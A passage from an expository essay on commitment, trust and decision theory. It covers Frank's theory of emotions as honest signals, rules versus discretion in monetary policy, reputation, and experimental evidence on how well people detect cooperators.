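The economist Robert Frank had made a similar argument in the 1980s, most fully in the book *Passions within Reason* (1988). *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) starts with the example of blushing. A blush can expose a lie, which is embarrassing, but people known to blush when they lie are easier to trust. Frank concludes that people can benefit from feelings that commit them to acts they would otherwise later want to avoid.

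Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* recounts an example of Frank's in which two people are considering opening a restaurant together, where each could cheat the other. If both care only about money, both will cheat, and knowing this, they may never open it. If each would feel too guilty to cheat, and each can see this in the other, they can go into business.

The same reasoning applies to threats. Frank's book opens with a massacre of some McCoys by some Hatfields, two feuding American families. The killers gained nothing from it, but other people have good reason not to provoke a family known to take revenge at any cost. (The McCoys were vengeful too, and two such families can end up like the two drivers who both throw out their steering wheels.)

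These feelings help only if others can detect them. According to Collins, in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, Frank argues that emotions are hard to fake. If anyone could imitate them, people would stop treating them as signals, and no one would gain by imitating them.

Frank expects honest people and cheats to coexist. To see why, suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the program games (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 4 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects), an honest person can give up 0.3 to be sure of finding an honest partner. Checking then gives her 2.7, while trusting whoever comes along gives her 3h on average, where h is the share of honest people. If h is below 90%, she checks, cheats are left to deal with each other for 1 each, and honesty spreads. If h is above 90%, she does better by not checking, so cheats earn more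 than honest people and cheating spreads. The population therefore stays close to 90% honest.

Biologists call this kind of theory a "green beard" theory, after an imaginary gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them kind to others who have one. A mutant with the beard but not the kindness would do even better, which is a weakness of such theories. Frank's theory is less vulnerable to this problem if the same emotion produces both the visible sign and the honest behaviour. For example, a person who blushes because she feels guilty can't easily stop feeling guilty and still blush.

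Experiments can test whether honest people come out ahead. Fehr and Fischbacher, in *Altruists with Green Beards* (2005), report that people predicted others' choices in a Prisoner's Dilemma better than chance, yet selfish players still earned more than those who cooperated on condition that others did. An honest person therefore comes out ahead only if others read her accurately enough, and respond strongly enough, to make up for what she loses to cheats. The result is awkward for Frank. His own standard, as restated in a reply, *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?* (2005), is that economists should attribute unselfish tastes to people only if those tastes plausibly don't put them at a disadvantage in competition for resources.

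*Emotions as strategic signals* objects to the game theory behind Frank's account, which it treats as a version of Gauthier's constrained maximisation. It argues that emotions can't commit people to cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but can in an *assurance game*, where each player wants to cooperate as long as the other does. Much of Frank's theory may survive this objection, since guilt can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into an assurance game. If guilt lowers a person's payoff from cheating a cooperator from 4 to 2, and cooperating is worth 3, she will want to cooperate with anyone who will cooperate with her.

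### Rules and discretion in monetary policy

Institutions can also lose by doing what is best at each moment. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) showed this for economic policy, with inflation as one example. Employers and workers agree on wages before they know how fast prices will rise. If prices then rise faster than they expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, firms hire more people and unemployment falls. Once wages are set, the central bank is therefore tempted to create more inflation than people expected.

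Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, give a simple formula for the bank's loss. With the weight on inflation set to 1, it is

L = ½π² − λ(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and λ is how much the bank values unexpected inflation. Inflation is harmful in itself, but unexpected inflation also brings a benefit.

If the bank takes expectations as given, it does best where π − λ = 0, so it chooses inflation of λ whatever people expect. But people can work this out, so they expect λ. With λ at 4%, discretion produces 4% inflation a year. Nobody is surprised, so unemployment doesn't fall, and the bank's loss is ½λ². If the bank could bind itself to zero inflation and people believed it, inflation, expected inflation and the loss would all be zero.

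The bank's loss in each case is:

| | People expect zero | People expect λ |
|---|---|---|
| Bank chooses zero | 0 | λ² |
| Bank chooses λ | −½λ² | ½λ² |

This is Newcomb's problem with different prizes. Choosing λ gains the bank ½λ² whatever people expect, like taking the extra $1,000, and being expected to choose zero gains it λ², like the $1 million. Since λ² is only twice ½λ², zero inflation is the better policy if people forecast the bank's choice with more than 75% accuracy.

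Kydland and Prescott point out that the problem arises even when people predict policy imperfectly. Suppose expected inflation moves by a fraction s of any change in the bank's policy. The part of the loss that depends on the policy is then ½π² − λ(1 − s)π, which is lowest when inflation is λ(1 − s). The best inflation rate is zero if expectations respond fully, λ/2 if they respond by half, and λ only if they don't respond at all.

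Kydland and Prescott stress that a policymaker can make the bank's mistake even if she considers the whole future, because by the time she acts, people have already made the decisions that her policy influenced. For instance, a government may not want people to build on a flood plain, but if they do, it will find it worthwhile to protect them with dams, so people who foresee this will build there.

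Nearly everyone already evaluates patents as a policy. Once an invention exists, the efficient act is to let anyone copy it, but hardly anyone recommends this because it would discourage future inventors. Economists instead ask how long patents should last.

A fixed rule simple enough to enforce may prevent the bank from responding to unexpected events, and could produce worse results than discretion, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) explains. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed that governments instead appoint an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the formula above, a banker who gives inflation twice the usual weight chooses λ/2, which reduces society's loss by three quarters. His proposal resembles Frank's idea about conscience, because the banker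 can do what seems best to her at each moment and still produce low inflation.

New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom drew on this research when they reformed their central banks from the early 1990s. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences says such reforms were arguably a cause of the low inflation that followed. The reforms are good evidence that institutions can benefit from being predictable. But they work through laws and appointments, which change what the central banker is able or willing to do. A causal decision theorist can therefore support all of them.

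### Reputation and repeated dealings

The colleague who lends $500 will see the borrower again on Monday. If she doesn't repay him, he will refuse to lend to her next time and may tell others. These consequences give her a causal reason to repay, and most everyday examples of trust involve a similar reason.

Reputation can be effective even if further dealings are unlikely. Suppose two people play the Prisoner's Dilemma above, each refuses to cooperate again once the other has defected, and each round has a chance w of being followed by another. Always cooperating yields an expected total of 3/(1 − w), and defecting now yields 4 + w/(1 − w). Cooperating is at least as good if w is one third or more.

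Barro and Gordon apply the same idea to the central bank. In their model, people who have been caught out expect inflation of λ for one period and then trust the bank again. Cheating on a rule of zero inflation gains the bank ½λ² now and costs it ½λ² in the next period. Because the bank cares a little less about the future, it can't quite sustain zero. If it values next period's losses at β times today's, the lowest inflation it can sustain is

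λ × (1 − β)/(1 + β)

With β at 0.9 and λ at 4%, this is about 0.2%. A central bank that follows CDT can therefore get nearly all the benefit of a binding rule, as long as it expects to keep dealing with the public.

Soares accepts that people probably came to care about reputation and honour in small groups that dealt with each other repeatedly, but replies that these habits still help them in one-off encounters. That may well be true, but a person's honesty with a stranger is weak evidence for it, because she could be acting from a habit that benefits her elsewhere. Collins is similarly unsure whether Frank's theory depends mainly on signals or on reputation.

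Del Corral (2015), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, treats reputation and social emotions as separate mechanisms that make promises credible. The two are hard to tell apart because they usually favour the same behaviour. They differ when nobody will find out what a person did, as with the restaurant partners. Reputation then gives one partner no reason to be honest, but the other may still have chosen her because of how she seemed.

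### Trustworthiness as something to cultivate

CDT can also recommend becoming trustworthy, because what a person practises this year affects how others see her next year. Soares agrees that a follower of CDT who knew about the interview in advance would commit to being bold, but adds that she would have to use something other than CDT during the interview.

That is correct if she only makes a resolution, but not if she changes the payoffs. Suppose she promises to pay a friend $50 if she is timid, or learns to enjoy speaking up enough to outweigh a $10 embarrassment. CDT then recommends boldness in the interview. Similarly, if keeping the $500 would make the borrower feel $800 worth of guilt, the borrower will prefer to repay on Friday. Frank's theory is about the benefits of changing payoffs in this way. It gives people a reason to want a conscience, but someone who has one can follow CDT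 and still repay.

A review of Frank's book in The New York Review of Books described a hint of paradox in the claim that impulsive, emotional people do better for themselves than calculating, selfish ones. Parfit's distinction between benefiting from having a disposition and benefiting from acting on it mostly resolves the paradox.

Defenders of policy-level evaluation can answer that feelings are a clumsy tool. Guilt can trouble people who have done nothing wrong, and a vengeful temper that deters one enemy may start a feud with another. Feelings also change slowly. Soares concedes that nobody suddenly becomes reliable, so a follower of CDT who discovers the value of trustworthiness the night before she needs it may not become trustworthy in time. Someone who can act on the best policy directly doesn't need to acquire new feelings first.

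However, other people may be detecting the feelings. They can see guilt or nervousness in a face, but it is less clear that they can see which decision theory someone follows. If the borrower intends to repay only because she has compared two policies, she may look no more trustworthy than someone who intends to keep the money. Her reasoning would then do little to help her get the loan unless it also made her calmer or more sincere when she asked for it.

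### Embezzlers and voters

Neal objects to treating the one-off Prisoner's Dilemma and voting in large elections as if they were Newcomb's problem. In Neal's version of the dilemma, two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, have each arranged for their employer to pay the other $1 million. Each can secretly replace that payment with $1,000 to herself before they flee abroad. They care only about money and will never meet again.

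Under causal decision theory (CDT), Alice should take the $1,000 because she can't affect what Sue does. Evidential decision theory (EDT) may favour leaving Sue's payment alone, because Alice's cooperating is evidence that people like her cooperate. For EDT to favour this, her choice only has to shift her probability that Sue cooperates by 0.05 percentage points in each direction. Neal calculates that it does so unless she already has evidence equivalent to about 1,000 observed cases, split evenly between cooperating and defecting.

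But nobody has predicted what Alice in particular will do. Sue's choice predicts any other embezzler's choice as well as it predicts Alice's. Neal therefore compares the dilemma to the impersonal problem, in which a survey of Toronto determines what is in everybody's box. If embezzlers from one population are paired at random, those who cooperate end up $1,000 poorer on average than those who defect. Cooperators could end up richer on average if there were several populations and each person were paired with someone from her own, but Alice can't choose which population she belongs to.

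Voting has the same structure. Suppose a referendum passes only if more than half of those eligible vote yes, and a supporter knows that her own vote almost certainly won't decide it. EDT may still recommend voting, because her vote would be a sign that other supporters will vote too. Neal's next example makes this reasoning look odd. A liberal woman is both tolerant and conscientious. Tolerant people lean liberal, and conscientious people lean conservative. She thinks her decision to vote is a sign of what other conscientious people will do, and most of them support the other side. By EDT, she should stay home to avoid bad news about conservative turnout.

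Neal's argument assumes that voters are selfish. Neal notes that voters who care about everyone else have a causal reason to vote, because a larger electorate lowers the chance that one vote decides the election but raises the number of people who benefit if it does.

These are good reasons not to treat every correlation between people as a reason to cooperate. They don't affect the job interview, where the interviewer has looked at this particular candidate. FDT can also still recommend cooperating in the dilemma itself. Suppose a share s of embezzlers decide by the same function as Alice. Under FDT, cooperating gains her s × $1 million and costs $1,000, so she should cooperate if more than one embezzler in a thousand reasons as she does. But Neal stipulates that neither woman knows much about how the other decides, and there is no agreed test for whether two people compute the same function.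 Soares's starting example avoids this difficulty by having an agent trade with an exact copy of itself, but people don't meet exact copies of themselves.

### What is left at the moment of choice

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez doubts that anyone faces a real Newcomb problem. As the blogger Coelho reports the argument, a person has to know her own beliefs and preferences to see that EDT and CDT conflict. Once she knows them, her choice gives her no further evidence of what others expected of her. Bermúdez applies this to monetary policy. The public bases its forecast on the central bank's aims, which the bank already knows, so choosing zero inflation gives the bank no new evidence about the forecast, and EDT agrees with CDT.

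If this is right, EDT and CDT no longer disagree, but the bank still loses ½λ². People expect inflation because of how the bank decides, whether or not the bank learns anything by deciding. Policy-level evaluation still favours zero inflation, for the same reason that it favours leaving $1,000 beside a full transparent box.

CDT already recognises most of the borrower's reasons to repay on Friday. If she may need another loan, she has a reason to repay, and if she would feel guilty about keeping the money, she probably wants to. Policy-level reasoning makes a difference only if she is leaving town, nobody will hear what she did, keeping the money wouldn't trouble her, and her colleague lent it because he correctly judged that she would repay anyway. She is then in the same position as Parfit's hitchhiker at the cash machine, and the fact that people often gain from being trusted doesn't settle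 what she should do.

Even if she accepts policy-level evaluation, she has to estimate how her colleague decided to lend to her. Suppose the loan was worth $2,000 to her, perhaps because it saved her from eviction. If she gets the loan, she ends up $1,500 better off by repaying it and $2,000 better off by keeping the money. Repaying is the better policy only if it makes people at least a third more likely to lend to her. If her colleague went by her job and age, or lends to everybody, her policy doesn't affect whether he lends, and keeping the money is better under policy-level evaluation as well as CDT.

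## How well people read one another

Repaying is the better policy for the borrower only if it makes people sufficiently more likely to lend to her. Frank's theory of honest emotions and Soares's argument about first impressions rely on a similar difference in how people respond, and psychologists and economists have tried to measure it.

### The break-even condition

Suppose a woman meets a partner once. The partner's cooperation is worth b to her, and cooperating costs her c whatever the partner does. Let r₁ be the chance that partners cooperate with someone who will cooperate, and r₂ the chance that they cooperate with someone who will defect. The two dispositions are worth

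- cooperating: r₁b − c
- defecting: r₂b

A cooperative disposition therefore pays when (r₁ − r₂)b is greater than c, or equivalently when b/c is greater than 1/(r₁ − r₂).

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the program games, b is 3 and c is 1, so the gap between r₁ and r₂ must be more than a third for cooperators to earn more than defectors. If partners cooperate with 80% of cooperators and 40% of defectors, cooperators average 2.4 and defectors 2.2. With rates of 70% and 50%, cooperators average 2.1 and defectors 2.5.

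The loan is a slightly easier case, because the borrower bears the cost only if her colleague has lent her the money. Repaying is better when r₁(b − c) is greater than r₂b, so b/c has to exceed r₁/(r₁ − r₂).

Most experiments ask people to predict what someone will do, without having them risk anything on what that person does. Calculating r₁ and r₂ from the results therefore requires assuming that people cooperate with those they expect to cooperate.

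### Predictions after a conversation

*We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) combines six experiments on whether people can predict a partner's choice after talking to her. Frank published the best known of these in 1993 with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan. Ninety-nine students who had not met before talked in groups of three for half an hour, knowing that each would then play a Prisoner's Dilemma with the other two. They could promise to cooperate, but nothing enforced the promises. Each student predicted the choices of the other two, which made 198 predictions.

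These predictions were right 11 percentage points more often than chance, according to Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012), in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?* "Chance" here means the accuracy the students would have had if they had predicted cooperation just as often but for people picked at random. If a share q of the players cooperate, a little algebra gives

r₁ − r₂ = (accuracy − chance) / 2q(1 − q)

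The divisor is never more than a half, so the gap was at least 22 percentage points. If three-quarters of the students cooperated, it was 29 points. Cooperating would be the better choice if b were more than 4.5 times c with a 22-point gap, or more than 3.4 times c with a 29-point gap.

In the game the students played, however, a partner's cooperation was worth $2 and cooperating cost $1. With a ratio of 2, the gap has to be more than 50 points for cooperators to come out ahead. If the students had acted on their predictions, defectors would still have earned more.

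Belot and colleagues object to this measure of chance. Suppose three-quarters of players cooperate and people predict cooperation three-quarters of the time. Chance accuracy is then 62.5%, and 11 points more is 73.5%. Someone who predicted cooperation for everybody would be right 75% of the time. By that standard, the students' half-hour of conversation did not help them. This is a fair criticism of the claim that they were good forecasters, but it doesn't affect the break-even condition, which depends only on whether people treat cooperators and defectors differently.

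Sparks and colleagues ran three similar experiments with students in Canada and reanalysed one that the economist Jeannette Brosig had published in 2002. They report odds ratios, which compare the odds that someone predicts cooperation from a cooperator with the odds that she predicts it from a defector. A ratio of 1 means that people can't tell the two apart. An odds ratio alone does not determine r₁ − r₂, so the last column of the table assumes that people predict cooperation from 60% of defectors.

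| Experiment | People | Predictions | Conversation | Odds ratio | r₁ − r₂, if r₂ is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig | 143 | 394 | Pairs, 10 minutes | 2.58 | 19 points |
| Canada, study 1 | 60 | 168 | Groups of 3 or 4, 25 minutes | 0.90 | −2 points |
| Canada, study 2 | 84 | 167 | Groups of 3, 30 minutes | 2.19 | 17 points |
| Canada, study 3 | 158 | 283 | Groups of 2 or 3, 10 to 20 minutes | 4.00 | 26 points |

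The pooled odds ratio for all six experiments is 2.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57. On the same assumption, people expect cooperation from 77% of cooperators and 60% of defectors, a gap of about 17 points. Cooperating then has the higher expected payoff if b is more than six times c, though this threshold ranges from about 4 to 15 times c across the confidence interval. Changing r₂ could raise the gap to at most about 19 points.

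The six results vary much more than sampling error would explain, so the average may not describe any particular setting well. Sparks and colleagues also left out players who openly said they would defect, and partners believed every one of those players. The estimate therefore applies to defectors who did not reveal their intentions.

Suppose these figures applied to the borrower, whose $500 loan is worth $2,000 to her. A policy of repaying would be worth 0.77 × $1,500, or about $1,150, and a policy of keeping the money would be worth 0.6 × $2,000, or $1,200. Keeping the money would therefore be the slightly better policy. Repaying would be better only if the loan were worth more than about $2,300 to her.

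### A televised game

Students playing for a few dollars may not try hard to deceive each other. Belot and colleagues studied a Dutch game show in which two finalists made short speeches to each other, then each chose to share or grab a prize with a median value of €1,683. If both shared, they split it. If only one grabbed, that player took everything, and if both grabbed, they got nothing. Across 69 episodes, 43% of the players shared.

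The researchers showed episodes to 169 people, mostly students, and paid them according to how accurately they stated the probability that each player would share. The viewers estimated on average that 43% of players on the show as a whole would share, which was correct. Their average estimate rose to 52% when they were asked about particular players they had just watched. People apparently trust an individual they have seen more than they trust people in general.

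Their probabilities were 7 points higher for players who shared than for those who grabbed. If partners' willingness to cooperate rose in step with these probabilities, cooperating would be worthwhile only if b were more than about 14 times c.

But people often have to make a yes-or-no decision. Two colleagues who put the borrower's chance of repaying at 56% and 49% may both lend, or both decline. When Belot and colleagues converted each probability into a prediction of "share" or "grab", only 52% of the predictions were right, no better than chance. Even if the two points above 50% were real, they would imply a gap of about 4 points and a break-even ratio of about 25.

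Some of the 7 points also came from the players' sex, which they could not change. Women were 19 points more likely to share than men, and viewers rated their probability of sharing about 8 points higher. Since about 37% of the players were women, this alone would create a gap of roughly 1.5 points between sharers and grabbers. A man would not gain that part of the gap by deciding to share.

The players' promises were a much better clue than the viewers realised. Of the players who volunteered a promise to share, 73% shared, compared with 28% of those who made no promise. Yet a voluntary promise raised viewers' estimates of the chance that a player would share by only about 5 percentage points, and viewers could not tell which of these promises were lies.

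Viewers did better when the host unexpectedly asked a player what he or she intended to do. Nearly every player asked said "share", but only 26% of those who said it did. After hearing the answer, viewers raised their average estimate of the probability that the player would share by 10 points for players who were telling the truth and lowered it by 4 points for those who were lying. A surprise question may make it harder to lie convincingly, but the evidence is weak because only about five of the players asked told the truth.

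### Small talk

People often meet before they know they will need to trust each other. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, had 105 students chat in groups of three for ten minutes. The students learned only afterwards that they would play a Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the other two. Each could keep $3 or give it to the other player, who would receive $6.

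The students cooperated 66% of the time. They guessed their partners' choices correctly 109 times out of 206, when chance would have given 108.1. In 87% of cases, students guessed that a partner would make the same choice they had just made toward that partner. Perhaps defectors expected defection because it excused their own, or perhaps people assume that others are like themselves. The students had to choose before they guessed, which may have made their guesses match their choices more often.

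Manson and colleagues also showed videos of the conversations to other students. Those who didn't know about the game while watching did somewhat better than chance, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance. This advantage came entirely from guesses about the opposite sex, which the researchers had not predicted. Those who knew about the game did no better than chance.

| Who was predicting | r₁ − r₂ | Cooperating pays if b/c is above |
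|---|---|---|
| Frank's students, after 30 minutes | 22 to 29 points | 3.4 to 4.5 |
| Players in all six experiments | about 17 points | 6 |
| Viewers of the game show, stating probabilities | 7 points | 14 |
| Viewers of the game show, yes or no | about 4 points | 25 |
| Students after small talk | about 1 point | 100 |
| Viewers of small talk, unaware of the game | about 10 points | 10 |
| Viewers of small talk, aware of the game | about 3 points | 29 |

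How common such ratios are depends on the situation. Parfit's hitchhiker values her rescue at 1,000 times what she would have to pay, so she would have enough reason to be someone who pays even if the driver were only very slightly more likely to rescue such people. The job candidate in Soares's example risks $10 of embarrassment for a job worth $100,000. Even very poor mind-reading is enough in these cases. But in an exchange where each side gains two or three times what it gives up, none of the gaps in the table would be enough on its own to make cooperation worthwhile.

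The contrast between small talk and the earlier experiments is a problem for Soares's emphasis on first impressions. People seem to read each other best when they have discussed the choice they are about to make. If so, they may rely less on whether someone has a trustworthy manner than on how that person makes a particular promise.

### Choosing a partner

In Frank's theory, honest people benefit because others seek them out. Myagkov and Orbell tested this more directly in *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* by letting students choose whom to play with. The students sat in groups of fourteen, in view of each other. They first played five rounds with unknown partners, which showed how cooperative each student was, and then took turns picking partners or bidding for them.

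The students preferred defectors. In the two runs of the experiment, 23% and 21% of the most cooperative students attracted no partner in a round where students chose freely, compared with 7% and 8% of those who had never cooperated. Defectors also attracted higher bids. If a cooperative disposition makes someone less likely to be chosen, r₁ − r₂ is negative, and the disposition is not advantageous at any ratio of benefit to cost.

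Only 27 of the 234 students counted as highly cooperative, so a few unappealing people among them could have strongly affected the result. The result also doesn't show why the defectors were popular. Myagkov and Orbell think the defectors were better at persuading others of their good intentions than others were at detecting the deception.

### Faces and friends

Slepian and Ames (2016) asked independent judges to rate how trustworthy people's faces looked in photographs. Two days later, the people photographed said how they expected others to judge them, then chose whether to lie or tell the truth to each of ten counterparts.

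Slepian and Ames predicted that any link between faces and honesty would come from these expectations, because people who look trustworthy get used to being trusted and act accordingly. If they are right, a photograph can help predict whether someone is honest, but this gives no one a reason to be honest, because a person who decided to tell the truth from now on would look the same as before.

The colleague who lends $500 knows the borrower, so he has more to go on than a photograph. Vernarelli (2016), in *Predicting Altruistic Behavior and Assessing Homophily*, studied thirty members of an American college sorority. Each privately divided $10 between herself and an anonymous student outside the group, then predicted how much each of the others had given. Their predictions were better than chance, and were more accurate the closer they felt to the person.

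Earlier results conflict. In a study Vernarelli describes, German schoolchildren could predict the generosity of classmates they liked or disliked, but not of those they had no opinion about. In another study, American students each brought a friend to the laboratory, and their predictions were no better than chance. Vernarelli's design has the advantage that the women gave up real money and knew nobody could trace their choices.

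These experiments measured amounts given away, so they don't give a value for r₁ − r₂. They also make it harder to separate a person's disposition from her reputation, because a friend knows how she has behaved before.

### Helping without checking the cost

Besides predicting what someone will do, people may care how that person decides, like the imaginary Omega that pays only for choosing alphabetically. The psychologist Jillian Jordan and colleagues tested this in two experiments published in 2016.

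In one experiment, participants deciding whether to help another person could first look up exactly what helping would cost them. In the other, the researchers measured how long participants spent considering the cost. A new partner then decided how much money to entrust to each participant. Some participants knew that this partner would learn how they had made their decision, while others knew that the partner would learn only whether they had helped.

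Participants were more likely to help without checking the cost, or without dwelling on it, when the partner would find out. Partners trusted these uncalculating helpers more than people who had weighed the cost before helping, and the uncalculating helpers were in fact more trustworthy with the money.

Two people can therefore perform the same helpful act and be treated differently because of how they decided. Someone who checks the cost presumably means to refuse if it is too high, while someone who doesn't check will help at any cost in the range. Not checking is thus evidence of a more generous policy, and partners may have been responding to that rather than rewarding the procedure for its own sake. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need helpers who checked the cost but who everyone knew would have helped anyway.

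On either explanation, a person who decides case by case whether helping is worthwhile will lose some trust. Policy-level evaluation doesn't have to cause this loss, because a woman can work out in private that she does best by helping without checking how much trouble it will be, and then help without checking. Her calculation would reduce others' trust in her only if they could detect it.

### Does choosing a policy change the signals?

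Nearly all of these experiments compare people who chose to cooperate with people who chose not to, rather than assigning people to either group. The gap between r₁ and r₂ therefore shows how differently people treat the two groups, not what would happen to one person who changed her policy. Cooperators might be easier to recognise because they are warmer or grew up among kinder people. If so, a defector who adopted a policy of cooperating would lose c each time and still look like a defector. The same problem arose with Neal's groups A and B.

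In a better experiment, researchers would persuade randomly chosen people to adopt a policy of cooperating before they met their partners, then see whether the partners trusted them more. This would be hard to do, because paying people to cooperate would change their reasons as well as their policy, and some of those persuaded would probably change their minds.

Experiments on lying come closest, since researchers often tell some participants to lie and others to tell the truth. Belot and colleagues cite a review by the psychologist Aldert Vrij, who found that untrained observers classify about 54% of statements correctly. If half the statements are lies, observers believe true statements about 8 percentage points more often than false ones. This suggests that the decision to deceive changes the signals people give, but only slightly. Participants told to lie may feel less guilty than people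 who choose to lie, and so be harder to catch. On the other hand, these experiments test how people look while lying, and someone who intends to break a promise next month may feel quite sincere today.

In Jordan's experiments, more people helped without checking the cost when they knew a partner would find out, which shows that people can change some signals deliberately. A cheat can therefore imitate these signals, unlike the blushes Frank describes.

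The averages also hide differences between people. Manson and colleagues gave their students a questionnaire that measures traits such as callousness and willingness to manipulate others. After allowing for each guesser's own choice, they found that students were more likely to expect cooperation from people with high scores. The researchers think such people may be charming. The effect was modest and appeared in only some of their analyses, so it doesn't establish that practised deceivers generally escape detection.

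The break-even condition applies to each person separately. A woman who lies well has an r₂ close to her r₁, so she gains little from being honest even if most people would gain a lot. A nervous woman whom people distrust whatever she intends also gains little. The condition favours honesty most clearly for someone who is bad at hiding her intentions, if she has enough to gain from being trusted.
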